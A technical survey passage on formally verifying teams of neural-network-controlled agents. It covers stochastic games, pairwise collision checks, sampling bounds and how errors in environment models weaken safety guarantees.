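Suppose the two robots keep meeting in the corridor until they collide, robot 1 earns 1 for every safe pass, and β is 0.6. If V is the current estimate, the matrix contains 0 where the robots choose the same wall and 1 + 0.6V where they don't. The value of this matrix game is half of 1 + 0.6V, which becomes the next estimate. Starting from V = 0, the estimates are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.695, and they approach 0.714. The best strategy is still to toss a coin each time.

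### What the method assumes

Like percepts, rewards must be constant within each of finitely many regions. The environment's movement must also let the algorithm trace any finite set of regions back one step to another finite set. Invertible piecewise-linear movement meets this condition and keeps the sides of the regions flat. Each step can have only finitely many random outcomes, which excludes normally distributed noise. Yan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the game has a value and the iteration converges to it.

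They also assume that both agents know the full state. A strategy may therefore use a car's exact position, even when the car's network outputs only the cell. The network's percepts still determine which actions are available, how local states change and what the rewards are, but they do not limit the information a strategy can use. For a car that depends on its camera, the computed value may be too optimistic.

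### Two cars and two parking spots

In the case study, two cars drive around a square with sides of length 4, and a classifier assigns each position to one of 16 cells. The cars move 0.5 per step. Car 1 tries to park at its chosen spot, and car 2 tries to crash into car 1. If car 1 observes that car 2 is closer to the spot and both are heading there, it switches to the other spot with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it keeps its current spot. Car 1's reward is 1,000 for reaching the spot without a crash, 500 for reaching it with a crash, and −1,000 for a crash on the way.

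The iteration stopped after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, a little over an hour. Each of car 1's two possible targets has 4,096 regions, formed by the product of two 8 × 8 grids, one for each car. These grids are finer than the original 4 × 4 grid because of the half-cell steps.

Yan and colleagues describe two classifiers, a neural network with ten hidden neurons and a linear regression model whose cells are exact squares. They computed the strategies in this run with the regression model, not the network. The squares are an easy case because tracing their boundaries back by half a cell soon produces the same lines again. A network's slanted boundaries would produce shifted copies that rarely coincide, so there would probably be many more regions.

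The result is also hard to interpret as a safety guarantee. A "crash" means that the classifier puts both cars in the same cell, so two cars at opposite corners of a cell count as crashed although they are about 1.4 apart, while two that almost touch across a boundary do not. Discounting adds to the problem because, at β = 0.6, the penalty for a crash falls from 1,000 to about 78 if the crash happens five steps later. In one region, car 1 cannot avoid a crash, so it drives away from its target to delay the crash and reduce the penalty.

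### When the agents are not enemies

A zero-sum analysis gives a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do, but it may reject behaviour that is safe when the others also try to avoid a crash, as most pilots and drivers do. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each agent its own reward and computes equilibria.

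In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. If both robots in the corridor want to avoid a collision, "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third, each robot chooses its side by tossing a coin, and they collide half the time. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying. For example, a traffic light could pick one of the two safe combinations at random.

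An equilibrium guarantees much less than a zero-sum strategy. If robot 1 follows the first safe equilibrium and robot 2 follows the second, they both go left and collide. Knowing that an equilibrium is safe is useful only if the agents can settle on the same one.

Because a game can have many equilibria, Yan and colleagues look for one with the highest social welfare, the sum of all agents' expected rewards. They also require it to be subgame-perfect, meaning the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game might reach. The game runs for a fixed number of steps, and rewards are not discounted.

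### How backward induction goes wrong

Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game with a fixed number of steps. It finds an equilibrium for each possible last step, uses the resulting rewards to solve the step before, and continues back to the start. If a step has several equilibria, keeping the one with the highest total reward seems sensible.

A two-step game in the paper shows why this can fail. One of the first-step outcomes leads to a second step, call it the branch, which has three equilibria:

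- Agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 8, a total of 8.
- Agent 1 gets 5 and agent 2 gets 2, a total of 7.
- Agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 1.6, a total of 1.6.

Backward induction keeps the first equilibrium, so agent 1 expects no reward from the branch and avoids it. The only equilibrium of the first step then gives agent 1 a reward of 1 and agent 2 a reward of 1 + φ, where φ can be any negative number. If φ is −1,000, the total is −998. With the second equilibrium, agent 1 would have entered the branch and the total would have been 7. The loss has no limit, because φ can be arbitrarily negative. It occurs even though every calculation is exact, because choosing the equilibrium with the best total at a late step can remove an agent's reason to reach that step.

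An exact solution has to consider all steps together. Yan and colleagues unfold the game from one initial state into a tree of everything that could happen and write the equilibrium conditions for the whole tree as a nonlinear program. The program grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they also offer an approximation called frozen subgame improvement. It starts with any subgame-perfect equilibrium, picks one path through the tree, freezes the strategies everywhere else and re-optimises along the path. Repeating this never lowers the total reward, and each round produces an equilibrium, though it may not be the best one.

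As in COOL-MC, the networks can have any architecture, because unfolding the tree only requires running them. But each result holds for only one starting state, whereas the MILP method covers regions of starting states.

### Parking and flying at equilibrium

The first test is a parking problem on a 5 × 4 grid, where the percepts give the cars' exact cells and there is no network. Each car loses 1 per move, and car 2 can earn a bonus of 5.5 by visiting a certain cell early. Backward induction found a Nash equilibrium with a total of −5, and frozen subgame improvement raised the total to −4.5. With correlated equilibria and only six steps, backward induction gave a solution in which car 2 collects the bonus and car 1 takes the nearest spot, which leaves car 2 without enough time to park. The improved solution parks both cars. The games have 258 states for six steps and 386 for eight, and every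 calculation took less than five seconds.

The second test uses the two aircraft again, now with real networks and random changes in how much the pilots trust the system. Trust tends to rise after a pilot follows an advisory and fall after a pilot ignores one. When the pilots maximise their altitude difference, the equilibrium strategies bring them to a safe distance sooner than the zero-sum strategies do, as one would expect when the other pilot is no longer an opponent.

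In another version, the pilots also care about trust and fuel, and the altitude limit is 200 feet. The uncertainty parameters affect how reliably trust changes. The table shows how many seconds backward induction takes to find equilibria.

| Uncertainty (own, intruder) | Seconds before loss of horizontal separation | States | Building the model | Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium | Altitude difference (feet) |
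|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 82 |
| 0, 0 | 3 | 836 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 123 |
| 0, 0 | 4 | 6,997 | 36.6 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 199 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 2 | 251 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 82 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 123 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 4 | 36,639 | 1,497.2 | 26.7 | 5.8 | 199 |

Without uncertainty, each extra second multiplies the number of states by about 8.4. At that rate, a ten-second encounter would have about 2.4 billion states. Building the model is the slowest part and took 25 minutes for the last row.

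With two or three seconds left, the pilots always follow their advisories. With four seconds left, they ignore 20 to 25 per cent of them to save fuel, and the altitude difference ends 1 foot below the 200-foot limit. An equilibrium is optimal only for the rewards the modeller chose. These rewards allow the pilots to accept slightly less separation to save fuel, so an engineer who needs 200 feet has to make it a constraint.

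### One agent with limited information

When agents know only their percepts, each has to form a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. If both agents have partial information, each also needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by letting agent 2 see everything, including agent 1's percepts, so that it can work out what agent 1 believes. Agent 1 learns about the environment only through its network. The game is again zero-sum and discounted. If agent 2 represents an attacker or an unpredictable pedestrian, overestimating what it knows is a conservative assumption.

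The solution method maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. Starting from the initial belief, it solves the matrix game for both bounds, then moves to the possible next belief where the gap between the bounds matters most, given that belief's probability. It tightens the bounds at each belief it visits and stops when the gap at the initial belief is below a chosen limit. Yan and colleagues prove that it always stops. Their implementation represents a belief by a finite list of weighted positions. This makes the sums easy to compute, but approximating a continuous belief well may take many positions.

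In one case study, a pursuer chases an evader and uses a neural network to identify which of nine cells the pursuer is in. Yan and colleagues trained two networks, one of them deliberately coarse. In simulations, the pursuer with the coarse network repeatedly misjudged its position and moved the wrong way. The evader's optimal strategy exploited these mistakes, and the pursuer did considerably worse. Here the game tests the trained network, because it measures how much an opponent can gain from the network's errors.

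In the other case study, a network trained on video data of real pedestrians uses two successive positions to classify a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross the road. The car chooses its acceleration using these labels and its own speed. The pedestrian knows the full state and may cross or turn back at the worst possible moment. The car's strategy is therefore cautious by design, since real pedestrians do not deliberately exploit a classifier's errors.

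Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, study systems in which the number of agents is a parameter, so a proof can cover teams of any size. Yan and colleagues mention a continuation of their partially observable model that computes strategies online. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) addresses computing strategies for logics of the ATL family.

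### Putting a trained policy into the game

None of the strategies computed above comes from a trained policy network. A proof that a good strategy exists does not show that a trained agent uses it. In the corridor, robot 1 can guarantee a safe pass with probability 0.5. A network that always goes left guarantees a probability of 0, and one that goes left with probability 0.6 guarantees only 0.4, because robot 2 can always go left.

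To verify a trained policy against opponents that choose their own strategies, we must fix the policy and leave only the opponents' actions open. In a stochastic environment, the game then becomes an MDP in which the opponents make all the choices, and the highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability under any strategy they could use. In a non-deterministic environment, we add the opponents' actions to the list of possible responses and apply the bounded or unbounded methods from earlier sections.

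The models with neural perception can express this too, at least for policies without memory that choose one of finitely many actions deterministically. The modeller treats the network's chosen action as the agent's percept and writes a rule that permits only that action. With one side fixed, the verifier only has to find the opponents' most harmful action at each step instead of solving a matrix game.

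## Can a team be verified one agent or one pair at a time?

A team of ten agents with five actions each has almost ten million joint actions, but only 45 pairs of agents. If a verifier could check each agent or each pair separately, the work would grow much more slowly with the size of the team, and many computers could share it. However, the team could still fail even if every separate check succeeds.

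### Working backwards from a collision

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) checks one pair of agents at a time. Its method, ReBAR-MA, computes which relative positions of two agents can lead to a collision at the next step.

The agents have ReLU networks without memory and move according to linear equations. Each network reads the measured state of the whole team, and the measurements may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. This error is the only uncertainty in the model, so a proof doesn't cover wind or other disturbances to the motion.

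For agents 1 and 2, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract agent 1's position from agent 2's. In these relative coordinates, the collision set stays in one place even though both agents move. In the main experiment, the agents collide if their positions differ by at most 1 both horizontally and vertically.
2. Write a MILP that contains both networks, the measurement error, the equations of motion and the condition that the next relative position is in the collision set.
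3. Pick a direction and let the solver find the most extreme current relative position in that direction. This gives a straight line with every dangerous relative position on one side of it.
4. Repeat this for other directions. Together, the lines enclose a convex polygon that contains every dangerous relative position.

The MILP represents the networks exactly. The over-approximation comes from the polygon, which is convex and does not account for the agents' absolute positions.

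If the polygon lies inside the collision set, two agents that are not colliding now cannot collide at the next step. The non-colliding states then form an inductive invariant, so the agents never collide.

Suppose two robots on a line collide when the gap between them is at most 1. At each step, each robot moves 0.2 away from the other if the gap is below 2, and 0.2 closer otherwise. Only gaps up to 0.6 lead to a collision, and those are already collisions, so the pair is safe. If each robot moves 0.6 per step instead, gaps from 2 to 2.2 lead to a collision. Robot 2 may be on either side of robot 1, so the dangerous relative positions run from 2 to 2.2 and from −2.2 to −2. The smallest convex set containing both ranges is the interval from −2.2 to 2.2, which includes harmless positions such as 1.5.

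The test is hard to pass for vehicles with momentum. If two cars are just outside the collision set and closing too fast to brake in time, no policy can prevent a collision, so the test fails unless the model excludes such speeds. Dong and colleagues can also work backward several steps by using each polygon as the target for the next calculation. This gives a guarantee for a limited number of steps from any relative position outside the polygons.

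The proof for unlimited time also assumes that the agents stay in the region of states that the MILP covers. A verifier has to establish this separately, because an agent that leaves the region may behave in ways the MILP does not model.

### When safe pairs make a safe team

Dong and colleagues prove that if every pair passes the test, no two agents in the team ever collide. This holds because any collision in a team is a collision between some pair, and because the MILP for agents 1 and 2 allows every other agent to be in any state. The MILP therefore covers whatever agents 1 and 2 do in response to agent 3. If it left agent 3 out, it would miss the case where agent 1 swerves to avoid agent 3 and hits agent 2.

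Leaving agent 3 open can cause false alarms, because agent 1 may swerve only in response to positions that agent 3 never takes. A verifier could reduce these false alarms by assuming that no pair is colliding at the current step. This isn't circular if the verifier checks every pair this way, since it assumes safety at the current step and proves it for the next.

Pairwise checks are not enough for requirements that involve three or more agents at once. If a bridge can carry two robots but not three, every pair can cross it safely, but the team may break it.

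### Ten agents, 45 pairs

The table shows the times for teams whose networks have two layers of 20 ReLUs. The last column is the time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Agents | Pairs | Seconds per pair | All pairs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 218 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 265 | 1.1 hours |
| 8 | 28 | 251 | 2.0 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 322 | 4.0 hours |

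Verifying ten agents would take about five minutes with enough computers to check all pairs in parallel. Each MILP covers one pair and has at most 80 binary variables for ReLUs, whereas a single MILP with all ten networks would have up to 400.

These runs do not prove any team safe. Dong and colleagues trained the agents to follow a fixed pattern of movement rather than to avoid each other, and then computed the regions where they might collide. They do prove safety in an example with one moving agent and one stationary agent. A forward calculation fails there because the moving agent can pass the stationary one on either side, and a convex set that contains both routes also contains the stationary agent.

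In another experiment, two moving agents use neural networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks learned from a million examples and had a mean squared error of only 0.001, but the method found dangerous positions outside the collision set in about 11 seconds. Measurement error may be part of the reason. Each measured coordinate could be wrong by 0.5, so the measured relative position could be off by 1, the full collision distance.

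The polygon contained every dangerous position found in two million random simulations, as well as other positions. Some of these others may also be dangerous but were missed by the simulations, and some may be included only because of over-approximation.

Agents that fail the test can still use the polygon while they operate. They check whether their possible relative positions overlap the polygon, and if not, they cannot collide at the next step. The check takes about 1.4 milliseconds per pair because it no longer involves the networks.

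Later work extends backward analysis to non-linear motion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states from which a system with a neural controller *may* reach a target from those from which it *must*. To prove that the system avoids collisions, the verifier needs a set that contains every "may" state and can include others. Such an over-approximation can't be used to prove that the system reaches a goal, because that proof needs a set that contains only "must" states.

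### Adding up the risks of pairs

Farooq and Iqbal apply the pairwise idea to a stochastic model of drones that search a grid for targets. The probability that any two drones collide is at most the sum of the collision probabilities of all pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(i and j collide), summed over all pairs i < j.

This inequality, the union bound, holds even if the collisions are correlated. With three drones, the sum is 0.12 per cent, and a direct check of the whole team gives 0.10 per cent. With seven drones, the sum over 21 pairs is 0.41 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent in simulations.

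The bound rises as the team grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a collision probability of 0.03 per cent, the bound for the team is 45 × 0.03 = 1.35 per cent. This exceeds the 1 per cent limit that Farooq and Iqbal set, although every pair is far below it.

The union bound also requires each pair's true collision probability within the full team, but their method only estimates it. Each model contains decision-tree copies of two drones' networks and treats the other drones as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The method therefore covers only the other drones' typical behaviour, whereas ReBAR-MA covers every position of the other agents.

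Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs. This raises the total from 0.41 to 2.09 per cent, although they claim it would still be well below 1 per cent. Their worst-case bound for the difference between the trees and the networks adds 0.021 for each of 200 steps, which comes to 4.2. They acknowledge that this is useless as a bound on a probability.

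### One agent at a time

ReBAR-MA doesn't handle agents with memory. Hosseini and colleagues handle them with exact encodings, but the calculation includes the whole team. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, is applied to each agent separately and covers a single decision. For a given environment state, it estimates the share of the agent's feasible hidden states that lead to an undesired action.

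A hidden state is feasible if some real history brings the agent to that environment state with that memory. RNN-ProVe tries to filter out the infeasible ones, which would cause false alarms:

1. During training, it records the environment state and the agent's hidden state at each step.
2. It uses these records to train a classifier, a second network that labels a hidden state as feasible or infeasible for a given environment state.
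3. It draws random hidden states and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each accepted hidden state and calculates the share that lead to the undesired action.

Marzari and Marchesini estimate this share because computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For a fixed observation, the policy is an ordinary network with the hidden state as its input. A known construction turns any formula into such a network, and the volume of the network's violating inputs gives the number of solutions.

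This result doesn't rule out good estimates, but a good estimate can miss a rare case. Suppose a formula with 50 variables has a single solution among 2⁵⁰ possible assignments. Estimating the fraction of solutions as zero is correct to 14 decimal places, but it doesn't show that a solution exists. A proof that the agent never chooses the undesired action would have to rule out even a case this rare.

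In the navigation tests, one agent crosses a grid and must not move into obstacles. In BoxPushing, two agents stand in front of a large box that neither can move alone, and both should push. The table shows the estimated share of violations, based on a million random hidden states, with margins of error at 99 per cent confidence.

| Test | Agents | Without classifier | RNN-ProVe | Slower comparison method |
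|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 1.43% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 1 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 1 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | over 45 minutes |
| BoxPushing, 10 × 10 | 2 | not reported | 1.18% ± 1.76 | not applicable |
| BoxPushing, 20 × 20 | 2 | not reported | 1.73% ± 2.12 | not applicable |

Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid is 17 times as high. RNN-ProVe takes less than 0.05 seconds in every row, while the comparison method needs about 18 minutes for the 8 × 8 grid. That method uses the same classifier, so its similar results do not test the classifier independently. On the 4 × 4 grid, however, Marzari and Marchesini also determined the feasible hidden states exactly, which gave a result of 1.44 per cent.

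In both two-agent tests, the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with any violation rate from zero to 2.9 per cent on the smaller grid and from zero to 3.9 per cent on the larger one.

A team's score is that of its worst agent. This can understate the risk that at least one agent fails, because different agents may fail in different situations. If each of ten agents independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the team's score is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them fails is 9.6 per cent.

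### Two robots at a free junction

Agent-wise checks suit BoxPushing because "both agents push" is true exactly when each agent pushes. But they can miss collisions at a junction. If the rule is "enter only if the junction is free", two robots that arrive together can both obey it and collide. If they always obey the rule, each robot's violation share and the team's score are 0 per cent, even if they collide.

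For a single step, checking each agent separately is enough if every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. At the junction, the engineer could let robot 1 enter or wait and require robot 2 to wait whenever robot 1 is there. Both possible combinations are then safe, as long as robot 2 can see robot 1.

Separate checks can also be too strict, because they allow for combinations of actions that never occur. Suppose the robots take turns and each remembers who went last. Each robot has a feasible memory that makes it enter, but the two robots never have those memories at the same time. Requiring that no combination of their individually possible actions could cause a collision would reject this safe team.

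In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues define a team violation as a violation by at least one agent and say that the worst agent determines the safety of the whole system. They leave open when verifying each agent separately is enough to guarantee team safety, and how to account for coordination that is implicit in the agents' hidden states. Their definition cannot settle the first question because, as the junction shows, it leaves out failures in which no agent breaks its own rule.

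*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) limits how agents interact so that separate checks are enough to verify the team. It divides a task into subtasks and attaches a contract to each. The agent that takes on a subtask must complete it within a time limit and with at least a given probability, from every state in which the subtask can begin. Only one subtask runs at a time, and idle agents must not interfere.

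Under these conditions, the team's success probability is at least the product of the probabilities in the contracts. In one test, a chess knight, rook and king press plates to open the gates of a maze. The final plan has six subtasks with estimated success rates between 0.98 and 1, which multiply to about 0.96. These rates come from simulated runs, so they are not guaranteed to hold from the worst starting state. The agents also store their policies in tables rather than neural networks.

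### Three different numbers called probability

RNN-ProVe's results are easy to misread because three different quantities can go by the name "probability".

| Quantity | Example | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event | The robot slips with probability 1/3 | The environment and the policies |
| Share of hidden states | 1.42% of accepted hidden states lead to a bad move | The policy and the set of hidden states |
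| Confidence | The margin of error holds with 99% confidence | The sampling procedure |

Marzari and Marchesini describe the share of violating hidden states as the probability that the policy behaves badly. That is correct only if all feasible hidden states are equally likely. Suppose a robot's memory is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot drives into a wall whenever the number is above 0.99. The share of violating hidden states is 1 per cent, but if nine runs in ten leave the memory at 0.995, the robot hits the wall in at least 90 per cent of runs.

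The confidence level describes how reliable the estimate is, so even an agent that fails every time can have an estimate with 99 per cent confidence. At that level, if many analysts repeated the sampling, at most about one in a hundred would get an estimate that misses the true share by more than the margin.

### How many samples are enough?

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. If p is the true share of violations and p̂ is the share among N independent samples, then

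P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. Solving 2e^(−0.0002N) = 0.01 gives N = ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or its hidden state. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini needed 127,359 accepted hidden states for the same margin, almost five times as many, because their margin also has to cover mistakes by the classifier. It consists of about 0.485 percentage points for sampling, another 0.485 for uncertainty about the classifier's error rate, and 0.03 for the error rate they measured on data not used to train the classifier.

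The printed margins match this calculation only if the number of held-out examples always equals the number of hidden states the verifier accepts. There is no obvious reason for the two numbers to be equal, because the held-out examples are used to test the classifier and the accepted hidden states are used to test the policy. If there were fewer held-out examples than accepted hidden states, the true margins are wider than the printed ones.

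A larger problem is that the margin can understate the effect of the classifier's mistakes. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong for 1.64 per cent of the held-out examples. The verifier drew a million random hidden states and accepted 127,015. If the classifier was wrong at the same rate on the million, it mislabelled 16,400 states, equal to 12.9 per cent of the number accepted. The margin adds only 1.64 percentage points for these mistakes because the theorem divides by the whole hidden space, while the reported estimate divides by the accepted part.

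The error rate may also be higher for random hidden states than for held-out ones, which come from the agent's training runs. In a discrete environment, a run of limited length has only finitely many possible histories, so the feasible hidden states are isolated points with zero total volume. A random draw will almost never hit one exactly, so the classifier has to accept the regions around them. The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the share of violations among the hidden states that the classifier accepts, rather than among the feasible ones.

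In a stochastic environment, an engineer can also avoid both the classifier and the decomposition by sampling, which means simulating the whole team many times and counting the runs that end in a collision. About 26,500 independent runs are enough to estimate the collision probability to within one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, however many agents the team has. If none of 459 runs ends in a collision, the engineer can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the probability is below 1 per cent, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a collision.

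A non-deterministic environment has no distribution from which to draw these runs. The engineer would have to choose a distribution, and the estimate would apply only to that one.

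## What happens when the environment model is wrong, and which model should be used?

A proof about a model applies to the real environment only if the model's assumptions hold there. A non-deterministic model assumes that its list of outcomes is complete. A stochastic model also assumes a probability for each outcome, so its results can be wrong even if the list is complete.

### Missing outcomes and wrong probabilities

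Two published models of VerticalCAS make different assumptions about how pilots respond to advisories. In the model by Akintunde and colleagues, pilots who are not yet complying accelerate in the advised direction. In the model by Katz and colleagues, a fifth of the responses to a climb advisory go the wrong way. If a pilot receives six climb advisories and the responses are independent, the probability that at least one goes the wrong way is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. The proofs by Akintunde and colleagues do not cover encounters in which this happens.

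An outcome missing from the environment model doesn't necessarily cause a failure. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for the car on a hill covers disturbances of up to 0.25 times the engine's full force. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still succeeded at every level below 0.5. A disturbance of 0.3 is therefore outside the proof, although the car did not fail at that level in the simulations.

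Stochastic proofs can have a similar margin. In the earlier lane example, a robot's deviation d doubles with probability 1/4 and otherwise halves, and the certificate d/8 bounds the risk of leaving the lane. The proof requires that the expected deviation never rises, which is true for any doubling probability up to 1/3. If the true probability is 0.3, the bound of 1/8 from d = 1 is still correct, but it fails at the earlier value of 0.4.

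If the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most η, its probability for any event over n steps is wrong by at most nη. With η = 0.001, the error over 100 steps is at most 10 percentage points.

Missing outcomes are easier to detect during operation than wrong probabilities. A single gust outside the modelled range shows that a set model is wrong, but it takes thousands of steps to distinguish a brake fault rate of 0.001 per step from one of 0.002. Over 10,000 steps, these rates produce 10 and 20 faults on average, and chance typically shifts each count by three or four.

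### Cutting off Gaussian noise

Suppose wind moves a robot sideways at each step by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Any distance is possible, however unlikely, so a set model that includes every possible distance allows the robot to leave any lane in one step. The property "never leave the lane" is then false whatever the network does.

The verifier can instead limit gusts to four standard deviations, or 4 centimetres, and prove that the robot stays in its lane for 1,000 steps under every sequence of such gusts. The probability of a larger gust is about 0.0063 per cent per step, so the probability of at least one over 1,000 independent steps is 1 − (1 − 0.000063)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 per cent.

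The proof and this remainder combine into one guarantee. The robot can leave the lane only if some gust exceeds the limit, so

P(leaves the lane within n steps) ≤ P(some gust exceeds the limit) ≤ n · P(one gust exceeds the limit).

The robot therefore stays in its lane for 1,000 steps with probability at least 93.7 per cent. The last inequality is the union bound, so this figure holds even if the gusts aren't independent. The table shows how the remainder changes with the limit and team size. Each of the four robots has two wind components, which makes 8,000 draws over 1,000 steps.

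| Limit (standard deviations) | Outside the limit, per draw | One robot, 1,000 draws | Four robots, 8,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0063% | 6.3% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 0.057% | 0.46% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% | 0.0016% |

A wider limit makes a gust beyond it much less likely, but the proof must then cover stronger gusts. No fixed limit gives a useful guarantee for unlimited time because, if the gusts are independent, one will almost surely exceed the limit eventually. An inductive invariant proved for the limited noise therefore gives a useful guarantee only for a finite number of steps.

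The remainder also depends on the far tails of the distribution, where data are scarce. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the gusts follow it with the same standard deviation, 0.62 per cent of them exceed the 4-centimetre limit, about 100 times as many as under the normal distribution. At least one gust then exceeds the limit in 99.8 per cent of runs with 1,000 independent steps. The 93.7 per cent guarantee is therefore wrong, although the proof for gusts within the limit remains correct.

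### The cost of assuming the worst gust every time

*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) finds this combination much more conservative than a direct analysis of the noise. A set model is conservative because it allows every gust to blow at full strength in the same direction. If a robot does not correct its course, 100 gusts of 4 centimetres can move it 4 metres. But if the gusts are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of only 10 centimetres, and the probability that the robot is ever more than 40 centimetres off course during the 100 steps is at most 0.013 per cent.

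A verifier can use the smaller distance without giving up its set-based tools. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) calls the method set erosion:

1. Find a distance r such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy system stays within r of a copy without noise.
2. Shrink the safe set by r on every side.
3. Prove that the copy stays inside the smaller set.

If the lane extends 50 centimetres to either side and r is 40, the copy has to stay within 10 centimetres of the centre. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) notes that any method for deterministic reachability can check this. Finding r is harder for neural agents than in this example, because the network may react differently to the two positions and push them further apart.

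The smaller distance of 40 centimetres assumes that the gusts are independent. If a steady wind repeats the first gust 100 times, the standard deviation of the total is 1 metre, and the robot ends up more than 40 centimetres off course with probability 69 per cent. The worst-case distance of 4 metres also holds for a steady wind.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose two robots each have a distance sensor that fails with probability 0.01, and they collide only if both sensors fail. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the failures always occur together, the probability is 0.01, a hundred times as high. Each sensor's failure rate is the same either way, so testing each sensor separately can't distinguish the two cases.

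Even a rare common cause can make joint failure much more likely. For example, if fog disables both sensors with probability 0.001, other failures are independent, and each sensor's overall failure probability is 0.01, then both fail with probability of about 0.0011. This is nearly 11 times the probability if all failures were independent. Teams whose agents all run copies of the same network also have a common cause of failure, because an observation that misleads one copy misleads every copy that receives it.

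A set model that allows every combination of working and failed sensors needs no assumption about independence. It shows that a collision is possible, but gives no rate. A stochastic model can represent the dependence correctly if the engineer has data on joint failures. Without such data, the verifier can fix each sensor's failure rate at 0.01, leave the joint distribution open and compute the worst case. The result is 0.01, which is cautious but usable.

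### Probabilities estimated from data

Engineers usually have counts of events rather than exact probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to turn counts into a model. Engineers estimate the probability of each transition by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the system took that action in that state. They then put a confidence interval around the estimate, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of this kind.

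An outcome that never occurred in the data still gets an interval. If a junction log covers 10,000 steps without a collision, the 95 per cent interval for the collision probability runs from 0 to 0.037 per cent. This helps only if the model lists "collided" as a possible next state, since a state missing from the model has no interval. A state-action pair with no data gets the interval from 0 to 1.

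All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the permitted error δ has to cover every transition. The simplest method divides δ equally among them. With 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.00005, and the upper limit for the unseen collision rises from 0.037 to 0.106 per cent, which makes this interval less than three times as wide.

The intervals form an interval MDP, whose worst case gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the bound is 0.2 per cent and δ is 0.05, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the intervals contain all the true probabilities, and therefore that the bound is correct.

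*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) turns a Gaussian estimate of a disturbance into a bounded range that is correct at any single state with probability p. If p is 0.95 and a run passes through 100 states, the union bound on the probability of at least one error is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Since this is above 1, the bound gives no guarantee for the whole run.

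Verifying liveness requires a further assumption, because a transition whose probability interval starts at 0 may be impossible. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, existing techniques often assume that the possible successors are known in advance, which lets them replace the lower limit of 0 with a small positive number. This again requires a complete and correct list of successors.

### Unknown quantities that affect several transitions

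Giving each probability its own interval ignores known connections between the probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. At each position, the probability of successful communication is a known weighted sum of θ₁ and θ₂.

Suppose data from one position show that θ₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and data from another show that the average of θ₁ and θ₂ lies between 0.8 and 0.85. Then θ₂ lies between 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.9. If the rover relies only on the second channel at a third position, the verifier has a range for that position before collecting any data there.

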